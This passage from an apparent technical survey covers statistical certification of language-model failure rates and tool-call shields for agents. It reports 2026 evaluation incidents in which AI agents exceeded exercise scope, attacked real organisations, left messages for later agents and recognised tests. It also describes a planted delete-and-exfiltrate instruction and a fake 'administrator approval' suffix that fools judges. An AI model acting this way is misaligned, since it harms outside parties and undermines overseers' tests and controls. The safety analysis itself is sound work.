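| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.9 million |

Even a good model will quite often fail a test that allows no failures. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 responses. Planning a larger test that allows one or two failures is safer.

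The formula in most textbooks, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, doesn't work when the sample contains no failures. The standard error is then zero, so the upper bound on the failure rate is also zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) compares the common intervals and describes Clopper–Pearson as guaranteed to reach its stated confidence, but conservative.

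Some authors use the two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit and allows an error probability of $\beta/2$ on each side. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 then takes 3,688 responses with no failures.

### Dependent samples

The formula assumes that each response is an independent draw. Suppose a test uses 100 prompts with 30 responses each, and that each prompt leads to a failure either every time or never. Then 3,000 responses without a failure carry no more information than 100, so the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

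Drawing a new prompt for each response gives a bound on the average failure rate over prompts. Drawing every response from the same prompt is also valid, but the bound then covers only that prompt. To certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for every prompt on a list of 1,000, with 95 percent confidence in the whole list, the issuer can divide the permitted error $\beta$ by 1,000. That takes 9,899 responses per prompt with no failures, or almost 10 million in total.

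### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the issuer sees one failure among the first 2,995 responses and continues to 4,742, hoping not to see a second. If the true rate is just above 1 in 1,000, each check alone would wrongly pass the model about 5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the two does is 7.6 percent. A third check, at 6,294 responses with two failures allowed, raises that chance to 9.4 percent. An issuer who samples indefinitely and checks after every response will almost surely see a bound below the true rate at some point.

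Fixing the sample size in advance avoids this. Alternatively, the issuer can use Ville's inequality, which holds at all times simultaneously. The issuer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by $0.9995/0.999$ after each safe response, and halves it after each failure. If the true rate is at least 1 in 1,000, the score is a supermartingale, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The issuer may therefore stop and certify a rate below 1 in 1,000 as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 5,987 responses if there are no failures, and about 1,385 more for each failure. A test without failures therefore needs roughly twice as many responses as it would with a fixed sample size.

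Testing several systems and certifying the one with the best result causes the same problem. If 20 models each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one produces no failures in 2,995 responses is 64 percent. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this when choosing a judge's instructions. The method generates candidate instructions from separate training data, then applies a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound to each, with a Bonferroni correction, which divides $\beta$ among the candidates. With 20 candidates, certifying a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a test with no failures requires 5,989 responses instead of 2,995.

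### Errors of the judge

The bound $\bar p$ limits the rate of flagged responses. If the judge flags a share $r$ of harmful responses, the rate of harmful responses is at most $\bar p/r$. But the issuer has to estimate $r$, often from few examples. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, a classifier finds 88 percent of 30 known cases, and a 95 percent interval for its true share runs from 72 to 96 percent. If $r$ is 72 percent, a bound of 1 in 1,000 on flagged responses becomes 1.4 in 1,000 on harmful ones.

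That correction is small, but it assumes that the judge catches the tested model's failures as reliably as it caught the examples it was tested on. A judge tested on crude examples may miss most of the subtle failures, and a larger sample of responses won't reveal this. To find out, people have to label some of the responses the judge didn't flag.

### Changed sampling settings

Nazeri and colleagues computed 99 percent Clopper–Pearson intervals for one model's rate of harmful responses to one prompt at two temperatures. They sampled four harmful responses at temperature 1.0 and none at 0.7, so the interval at 0.7 started at zero.

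An upper bound on the failure rate has to rise when a failure appears, so the interval's jump after each harmful response is hardly a fault, though it has been criticized as one. The more serious risk is that someone watches the interval during sampling and stops when it looks favorable, because its 99 percent confidence applies only to a sample size fixed in advance.

In another experiment, they tested Llama 3.1 8B at several temperatures by asking it for ways to rob a bank, letting it sample only from its ten most likely tokens. They found no harmful responses at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the upper end of the 95 percent interval at 0.6 was 7.7 percent. At 1.0, 8.6 percent of the responses were harmful, with an interval from 2.4 to 20.7 percent. The certified limit at 0.6 is thus below the rate observed at 1.0. Larsen's results showed the opposite pattern, so the failure rate has to be tested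 again whenever the setting changes.

### Exact lower bounds from the generation tree

Sampling rarely finds failures that are very improbable. Nazeri and colleagues therefore also compute a lower bound directly from the model's token probabilities.

They treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch is a partial text. Once the judge flags a partial text, the whole branch counts as harmful. Adding the probabilities of harmful branches that do not overlap gives

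$$\underline p=\sum_{y\ \text{found harmful}}\Pr(y\mid x)\ \le\ p.$$

If a search finds two separate harmful branches with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, the failure probability is at least 0.004, whatever the rest of the tree contains. Apart from rounding, the bound is certain, so it needs no confidence level.

The program can't explore the whole tree, so it uses the model's internal activity to estimate which branches are most likely to turn harmful. If the estimates are poor, the bound is weaker but still valid.

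The table shows results at temperature 1.0, with sampling from the ten most likely tokens.

| Model and subject of the prompt | Harmful share of sampled responses | 95% interval from sampling | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 | 0 to 28.4%* | $2.3\cdot10^{-14}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | $4.3\cdot10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosives | 0 | 0 to 6.4% | $1.3\cdot10^{-17}$ |
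| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 8.6% | 2.4 to 20.7% | $4.2\cdot10^{-9}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi intrusion | 4.7% | 0.6 to 16.1% | $5.2\cdot10^{-16}$ |

\* The upper end is for sampling from the twenty most likely tokens. With ten it is 26.4%.

The comparison is unfair to sampling because each method could generate only 1,000 tokens. The Phi-4 interval is as wide as one computed from about a dozen complete responses, while an ordinary test would use thousands. In most of the experiments, the judge was also just a list of words, so any refusal that mentioned a listed word would count as harmful.

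The bounds depend heavily on the settings. For Llama 3.1 8B and explosives, allowing twenty tokens per step instead of ten raised the lower bound from $1.3\cdot10^{-17}$ to $2.2\cdot10^{-7}$. The printed algorithm uses the probabilities after this limit on tokens is applied, so each bound holds for a system with the same limit, but not necessarily for one that samples from all tokens.

The printed algorithm also fails to remove a harmful branch after counting it in the second phase, so a program that followed it literally could count the same branch repeatedly and report a "lower bound" above the true probability. This may be only an omission in print, but a reviewer should check that the counted branches do not overlap.

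### Refuting a claim and establishing one

A lower bound on the failure rate refutes any claim that the rate is below that bound. For example, the bound of $4.3\cdot10^{-7}$ for Llama 3.2 3B refutes a claim that the model fails on this prompt at most once in 10 million responses. If the true rate equaled the bound, ordinary sampling would need over 2 million responses on average to find one failure.

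A lower bound below the claimed failure rate doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because the unexplored branches may add any amount of risk. In the bank robbery experiment, the observed failure rate was about 20 million times the exact lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues write that the harmful responses they found show that the model cannot be certified for safety. Those responses rule out almost-sure safety, but the lower bound of $4.3\cdot10^{-7}$ is compatible with a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million.

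An issuer needs an upper bound on the failure rate to establish a claim. The tree also provides one, which is 1 minus the total probability of the complete responses that the judge has found harmless. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, those harmless responses must account for at least 99.9 percent of the probability. That may be feasible if the model nearly always gives one of a few short refusals, but not if it writes long, varied answers.

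Importance sampling is a compromise. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample responses from unsafe versions of a model, which fail more often, and use them to estimate the original model's failure rate. The usual form of this method weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

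The estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, with probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version produces the first kind in half of its responses and the second kind in 1 of every 100,000. A test of 1,000 responses from the unsafe version then has a 99 percent chance of missing the second kind. If it does, the estimate will be about 1 in a million, while the true rate is about a hundred times higher. Nazeri and colleagues rightly class this approach as an empirical estimate without a guarantee.

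### A rate belongs to a distribution of situations

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate applies only to the situations tested. This limit mattered in several incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. AI agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network, but some went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic had searched its records after a similar incident at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026).

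Anthropic re-enacted the circumstances of recent cybersecurity incidents in simulation, and its model Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). AISI ran its own simulations of 100 scenarios, and Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an attack in 60 percent of them (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

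| What the investigators counted | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review, several models | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's wider scan, several models | 7 of about 481 million | 0.0000015% |
| AISI's evaluation, seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 | – | 60% |
| Anthropic's re-enactment, Mythos 5 | – | 82% |

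The first figure is not a general failure rate, because its denominator includes every run that might have had internet access, and most of those runs may never have offered an opportunity for such an action. The count was also incomplete because Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts. A later check found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further cases as severe. The resulting rate was almost 3,000 times lower than the first figure, although no model had become safer.

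The 82 percent applies only to a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, with an automated auditor actively trying to elicit misbehaviour. Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. If they arise in a share $w$ of episodes, and Mythos 5 behaves there as it did in the simulation, those episodes contribute $0.82w$ to its overall failure rate. That is about 1 in 1.2 million if $w$ is 1 in a million, and about 1 in 1,200 if $w$ is 1 in 1,000.

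AISI's 8 percent figure combines models with very different results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's rate at nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. The rate was one in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none in 44 for the other five models combined. The 95 percent interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10 to 36 percent if its runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some task prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

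In all these incidents the developers' usual safeguards against misuse were off. Internet access was a mistake in Anthropic's evaluations and deliberate in AISI's. A released product is a different system because its filters can stop an action the model attempts. Anthropic later ran a released model's classifiers on its first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. A certificate for the product would therefore require testing with those filters on.

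#### How much the situation changes the rate

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 in two other simulated scenarios. It tried to leave its permitted environment in 59 percent of runs in the first, and never carried out the attack in the second. The ranking of the models also changed between scenarios. Mythos 5 was the worst of eight models in the re-enacted evaluation, but an older model, Sonnet 4.6, did worse in the first of these scenarios, trying to leave its environment in 70 percent of runs.

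A single line of text can change the rate too. When Anthropic replayed part of an incident with Opus 4.7, the model acted against the real company's system in 69 percent of the replays. Adding a notice to the system's output that access was not permitted lowered this to 23 percent, and in most of those replays the model only read data. When the operator explicitly prohibited access, the model acted against the system in none of the replays.

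The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of Anthropic's runs but reached the final stage of an attack in only 0.3 percent of the runs by Järviniemi and colleagues. The two teams used different scenarios, and Anthropic counted earlier steps, such as faking an identity, as failures.

An issuer can transfer a bound from a test to a deployment if the two distributions are close enough. Let $p(x)$ be the failure probability in situation $x$, and suppose no situation is more than $R$ times as common in use as in the test. Then

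$$\mathbb E_{\text{use}}[p(x)]\ \le\ R\,\mathbb E_{\text{test}}[p(x)].$$

With $R=10$, a tested failure-rate bound of 1 in 1,000 supports a bound of 1 in 100 in use. If users meet a situation that the test could never produce, no finite $R$ exists and the bound does not transfer.

If a model recognises tests, its failure rate in tests may not hold elsewhere, because being tested is part of the situation it responds to. Opus 5.5 never reached the final stage in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues. If the 100 scenarios are treated as independent draws, this result would support a rate of at most 3 percent for such scenarios. But the newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from safer behaviour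 and how much from recognising the test.

Testing can also overestimate the failure rate. GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated in its reasoning that the results of its tool calls were fabricated. It might act more cautiously if it believed they were real.

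## Certifying the tool interface instead of the model

A language-model agent changes the world only through its tool calls. An issuer who controls which calls go through can therefore try to bound the harm without knowing how the model chooses its calls. Baheri and Wei do this with a shield. Their bound covers every policy that acts through the shield, so it still holds if the model or temperature changes.

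### Earlier shields

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an untrained policy tries actions at random. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule. It requires a model of the environment but not of the learner. Such a rule is too strict when almost every action carries some risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the lowest violation probability still achievable after each action. They block an action only if that probability is much higher than it is for the safest action.

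That comparison limits the risk of each step but not the total risk of the episode. If the safest action at each of ten steps has a 1 percent risk and the shield permits up to twice that, a policy can reach a total risk of 18.3 percent.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) points out this gap and proves that no shield can enforce a probability limit while leaving every safe policy unchanged. An example like the paper's shows why. A fair coin sends the system into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that always causes harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50 percent. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that leaves both such policies unchanged must also allow a policy that takes the harmful action in both rooms, because the history in either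 room could have come from a safe policy.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) get around this by making the policy declare in advance how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the example, it would have to choose one room. Their shield limits the policy's action probabilities, so it might allow a risky action with probability 0.1 but not 0.5. Enforcing this requires access to those probabilities, whereas enforcing a list of permitted calls requires only the call the agent proposes. They also learn their model from a simulator that they can query as often as they like for each action, while Baheri and Wei use the logs of an agent at work.

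### A few facts instead of a transcript

Baheri and Wei replace the agent's transcript with a few true-or-false facts that an engineer chooses, such as "the agent has write permission" or "a destructive call has gone through". Each combination of facts is a state $s$. The shield is a list $D(s)$ of the calls permitted in that state. The list always includes HALT, which ends the episode and hands control to a human. If the agent proposes a call that is not on the list, the operator can end the episode or block the call and ask again.

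The theory makes four assumptions:

1. The facts are sufficient. Given the current facts and the call, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of the next facts.
2. Harm is permanent. The engineer can ensure this with a fact that records whether harm has occurred.
3. Stopping is safe. This would fail if an agent halted halfway through a repair and left a firewall open.
4. The environment responds to the call and not to the caller, so the same call in the same state has the same outcome probabilities whichever model issues it.

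The engineer must also know every possible outcome of each call, but not how likely each one is. The bound can be invalid if the engineer omits a possible outcome, while including impossible ones only loosens it.

### Estimating one row from the logs

A row is a state paired with a call, and the logs show how often each outcome followed. But the agent that produced the logs reacted to earlier outcomes. If it repeated a call until the call succeeded, for example, the number of observations depends on the outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number $n$ for each row before looking at the logs, and use exactly the first $n$ observations. If a row has fewer, they treat its outcome probabilities as completely unknown.

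For every other row, the confidence set contains all distributions $q$ over the listed outcomes that are close enough to the observed frequencies $\hat p$:

$$\sum_{s'}|q(s')-\hat p(s')|\ \le\ r,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\beta}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible outcomes, $R$ is the number of rows, and $1-\beta$ is the confidence that all the sets contain the true probabilities. Moving probability from one outcome to another counts twice in the sum, so at most $r/2$ can move.

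Suppose a row has two possible outcomes, one good and one bad, and all 10,000 observations are good. With 20 rows and 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is $\ln 800\approx6.68$ and $r$ is about 0.037, so the confidence set still allows the bad outcome a probability of up to 1.8 percent. An exact binomial bound, with $\beta$ divided among the 20 rows, gives $1-0.0025^{1/10000}$, or about 0.06 percent.

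The first figure is 30 times higher because the formula ignores how rare the bad outcome is. The formula extends Hoeffding's inequality, and *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) shows in its derivation that the inequality's margin depends on the number of observations but not on the observed frequency. The margin therefore has to be wide enough for an outcome that occurs half the time. Over 10,000 observations, the standard error of that outcome's frequency is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.024 points for an outcome with a probability of 0.06 percent. As a result, the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while the binomial bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when no bad outcome has been observed. Reaching 0.06 percent with the Hoeffding margin would take about 9.3 million observations.

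*What Are the Odds?* (2024) discusses the binomial interval as an alternative to Hoeffding's inequality for such models, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the binomial interval. It would work here too, because under the first assumption the first $n$ outcomes behave like independent draws. If an agent can make this call ten times during a task, the certified risk is 16.8 percent with the wider Hoeffding margin and 0.6 percent with the binomial bound. With a risk budget of 5 percent, the Hoeffding margin would force the shield to restrict a call that is safe enough based on the logs.

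### The worst policy within the list

Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be the bound on the probability of harm with $k$ calls left. It is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 after HALT, and $\bar V_0$ is 0 in every other safe state as well. Otherwise,

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the confidence set for the row. The inner maximum moves up to $r/2$ of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones. The outer maximum picks the most dangerous permitted call.

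By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the logs, every policy that keeps to the list causes harm within $T$ calls with probability at most $\bar V_T(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This includes policies that sample, because their risk at each step is an average over permitted calls, which cannot exceed the maximum over those calls. The policy may use the whole transcript, because under the first assumption the transcript affects only which call the policy chooses. The same is true of the temperature, the model's weights and any malicious instructions the agent reads.

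The bound also allows for the agent's reactions to being blocked. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that runs without a gate (his term for such a filter) are not enough to predict the risk with one, because blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next. In a paired test on 389 tasks, a strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. Baheri and Wei do not need to predict these reactions because they assume the worst permitted call at every step.

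A shield based on one agent's behaviour lacks this advantage. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns the probabilities of moving between states from an agent's runs, and intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe is too low. In household tasks, this cut unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept 80 percent of the completed tasks. But the learned probabilities depend on the agent as well as its environment, so a new model requires new runs.

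To choose the list, Baheri and Wei start by permitting every call, then remove one at a time, preferably those the task seldom uses, until the bound meets the risk budget. The confidence sets do not depend on the list, so the same logs can be used to choose and certify it. A list that permits only HALT always meets the budget, but an agent cannot do any work with it.

### Tests with and without language models

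On the grid, where Baheri and Wei could calculate the true risk, one shield had a certified risk of 7.2 percent over 16 steps and a true worst-case risk of 0.9 percent. This caution meant that the shield blocked 50.5 percent of the available moves, when 25.5 percent would have been enough if the method could have used every observation instead of the first $n$ in each row.

The file-system task requires an agent to change a protected file after getting confirmation. The logs contained no harmful sequence, so the method that took observed frequencies as exact underestimated the risk. The robust shield treats a call that never occurred in a given state as unknown and forbids it if it could lead to harm. The shield ruled out 4.2 percent of the combinations of state and call. A simpler rule, forbidding every combination seen fewer than ten times, was also safe but ruled out 80.2 percent.

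Baheri and Wei then tested this shield, without refitting it, on seven controllers: the scripted agent that had produced the logs, and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each at temperatures 0 and 1. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table gives the results for five of the controllers.

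| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Task completed, no shield | Task completed, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

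None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. That count alone supports an upper limit of 0.29 percent on their average failure rate for this mix of tasks and attacks.

The certificate is stronger, since its bound rounds to zero for every policy, but the statistics contribute little to that result. With 4,000 observations per row, a permitted call that had harm as a listed outcome would add about 3 percent to the bound. A certified risk of zero therefore means that the lists of outcomes contain no permitted route to harm. Baheri and Wei knew the possible outcomes because they built the sandbox, but an engineer working with a real file system would have to establish them.

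The shield did not reduce the number of completed tasks for any controller in the table. The 3-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the shield, because after a block it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

Other enforcement methods have had larger drawbacks. In one of Ray's tests, a gate that used a small language model as its judge cut successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 percent of episodes, but it also blocked 78 percent of calls and lowered task success from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier that intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. That figure was at most 2.6 percent without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rate, but the agents seldom found a permitted alternative after a block. *MENTOR*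 (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a shield that also suggests a permitted next step.

### Where the assumptions fail

Suppose one fact records that the user has confirmed a deletion, but no fact records which file. The logged agent always deletes the confirmed file, so none of the 10,000 observations involves harm. A new model then gets confirmation for one file and deletes another. The state and the call match those in the logs, but the call now always causes harm, so the certified 1.8 percent is wrong. Nobody could have found the problem in the logs, because the old agent never produced such a history. Changing the model is safe only if the facts are sufficient for every history the new model can produce.

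Baheri and Wei test the first assumption by checking whether the next facts depend on the previous state as well as the current one. They found no such dependence with their full sets of facts. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, the test flagged 4 of 7 rows. They stress that the test can refute a set of facts but never certify one.

Some facts, such as whether an email contains personal data, also require judgement. Ray added a 16-token suffix claiming administrator approval to the text that language-model judges read. For 8 of 11 judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

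#### Arguments of a call

A delete call can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the path. Baheri and Wei let the engineer split a tool into classes, such as deletions inside and outside a protected directory, but this is harder when the danger depends on where an argument came from. In the retail tasks of Sah and colleagues, made-up identifiers accounted for nearly all of one model's violations. In one case, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it.

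Anand and colleagues check arguments against the history. If company rules require a distance check before a booking, a check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. Their method gives no probability bound, though, and they use language models to translate the rules from a written manual, without proof that the translation is right. Adding this much detail to Baheri and Wei's model takes many more observations. Recording separately whether the user has confirmed each of 20 files creates more than a million combinations, and every one that the agent can reach needs its own observations.

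#### Environments that react

The fourth assumption excludes environments that adapt to the agent. If fraudsters learn that a new model pays invoices without checking them, they will send more false ones. The "pay invoice" call will be the same, but it will lead to harm more often than it did in the logs. The theorem covers the worst permitted policy, but not an opponent who changes the outcome probabilities.

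#### Harm spread over several calls

The recursion covers whole sequences, so it can catch harm that no single call causes, if the facts include the relevant history. In the sandbox, one fact records an earlier destructive deletion, which allows the shield to block the email that would complete the harm. Running totals are harder to track. If the shield checks only that each transfer is below \$1,000, an agent can move \$9,000 in ten permitted transfers. Ray's solution is to keep a separate total for each recipient and day, which the gate checks before each transfer. A finite model can use rounded totals. If it rounds every amount up to the next \$100, a cap of \$1,000 needs only 11 levels per recipient.

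#### Harm that nobody defined

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can certify the user's intent, the state of the environment and the physical motion together, because the information for each becomes available at a different stage. A tool shield can still permit an authorised email that contains bad advice.

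*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review also found that guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. Baheri and Wei bound the risk of a whole task of up to $T$ calls, but they leave the specification to the engineer.

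### Correcting for imperfect facts

Baheri and Wei also prove a bound for facts that are not quite sufficient. Suppose that, among histories with the same facts, the outcome probabilities of a call differ by at most $\eta$, again adding up the absolute differences over all outcomes. Increasing every $r$ by $\eta$ makes the bound valid again, and raises it by at most

$$\frac{T\eta}{2}.$$

For a task of ten calls, $\eta=0.02$ adds up to 10 percentage points. To keep this to one percentage point, $\eta$ must be at most 0.002. The issuer has to declare $\eta$, because the logs give only a rough indication of it. The largest difference Baheri and Wei measured on the grid was 0.14, which is within the range that chance alone would produce. Over 16 steps, $\eta=0.14$ would add up to 112 percentage points. Their data showed no sign of a problem but could not confirm a useful tolerance.

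A small $\eta$ does not help with the deletion of the wrong file, because the deletion is certain to cause harm after one history and causes none after another, so $\eta$ is 2, its highest possible value. The correction also requires a complete list of the outcomes each call can have.

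## From a bound per episode to a budget for the deployment

A failure rate of 1 in a million per episode looks very low, but the operator of a popular model runs millions of episodes. If the episodes are independent and each fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ episodes is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\ \approx\ 1-e^{-N\varepsilon}.$$

If each of a million independent episodes has a 1 in a million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. The table also shows the per-episode bound needed to keep that chance within a budget of 1 percent for the whole deployment.

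| Episodes in the deployment | Chance of any failure at 1 in a million per episode | Rate per episode that keeps this chance to 1% | Tests without a failure to support that rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

In every row, the issuer needs about 300 times as many clean test episodes as the deployment has episodes. If the two numbers are equal, the issuer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a failure in the deployment is at most 95 percent. For a budget this small, the issuer needs a proof, a shield that leaves no permitted route to harm, or a much smaller deployment.

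All the episodes rely on the same test, so the limit on the total also holds with 95 percent confidence, however many episodes there are.

### Fixed quotas and shrinking allowances

The simplest way to divide a deployment budget $\Delta$ among $N$ episodes is to give each a quota of $\Delta/N$. By Boole's inequality, the total risk then stays within the budget, however the episodes depend on each other.

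The issuer has to know $N$ in advance, though. If the product sells well and runs three million episodes at the same rate, the limit on the total rises to 3 percent. A certificate based on quotas should therefore state the number of episodes after which it expires.

A budget can also cover an unlimited number of episodes if the allowances shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. For example, the $k$-th episode could get

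$$\delta_k=\frac{\Delta}{k(k+1)},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_k=\Delta\Big(1-\frac1{n+1}\Big)\ <\ \Delta.$$

This schedule is nearly useless for single episodes. With a budget of 1 percent, the allowed failure probability is 0.5 percent for the first episode, about 1 in 100 million for the thousandth and about 1 in 100 trillion for the millionth. The first thousand episodes use up 99.9 percent of the budget.

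This schedule works better when applied to years or model releases. If it is applied to years, the first year gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the tenth 1/110. At a million episodes a year, the permitted rate per episode falls from 1 in 200 million in the first year to about 1 in 11 billion in the tenth. Dividing the budget equally over ten years would keep the permitted rate at 1 in a billion for those years, but leave no budget after that.

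A schedule alone doesn't make a system safer. If a policy's risk per year is constant, it will eventually exceed the yearly allowance in any schedule with a finite sum, so the operator has to reduce the actual risk by improving the model, shortening the list of permitted calls or running fewer episodes. As within an episode, a year without failures doesn't restore that year's allowance.

Some developers track running totals within a single task, as Ray's gate does for transfers. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that counts tool calls, calls that change something, and tokens. It can detect, for instance, when a planted instruction makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The monitor sets each limit at the 95th percentile of the counts from harmless earlier runs of similar tasks. When the agent reaches a limit, the monitor prompts it to reconsider and raises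 the limit by half.

After ten such interruptions, the limit is 58 times its original level, so these allowances grow, whereas a finite budget would have to shrink. That is reasonable for an alarm that should not keep interrupting legitimate work. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the whole system cut the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 percent. But the growing limits do not cap the total. Only the limits from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails, stay fixed.

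### Failures that come together

Episodes can depend on each other, just as the steps within one episode can. The table compares three cases for a deployment of 100 episodes, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. In the second case, one deployment in ten has a fault, such as a bad software update, that gives each episode a 10 percent chance of failure, and the other nine have no failures.

| How the failures depend on each other | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
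|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 63% | 0.3% |
| A fault in one deployment in ten | 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| All together or none | 1 | 1% | 1% |

Expected harm is the same in all three rows if each failure does the same damage. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines the risk of an AI system as its expected harm over a stated period, so a budget for that risk can't distinguish these deployments. The difference may be decisive for an operator who can handle one failure a month but not a hundred in one day.

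If the episodes share an unknown failure rate $p$ and are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one failure is $1-\mathbb E[(1-p)^N]$. This is never higher than the value the independence formula gives for the average rate. However, assuming independence can greatly underestimate the chance of many failures. In the middle row of the table, five or more failures are about 30 times as likely as under independence.

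Shared causes also weaken the evidence from tests, just as repeated draws from the same prompt do. Tests can't detect a bad update that arrives after they are run.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in their training. They usually share a system prompt, filters and outside services too. A published prompt that gets past the safeguards works on every copy, and thousands of people may try it on the same day. Agents can also affect each other directly, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where later agents used messages and accounts left by an earlier one.

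Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. In the experiments they cite, running several versions in parallel made systems more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently.

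The same reasoning gives a formula for copies of a sampling policy. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of failure on prompt $x$. If two copies receive the same prompt and sample independently, both fail with probability

$$\mathbb E[p(x)^2]=\big(\mathbb E[p(x)]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}\big(p(x)\big).$$

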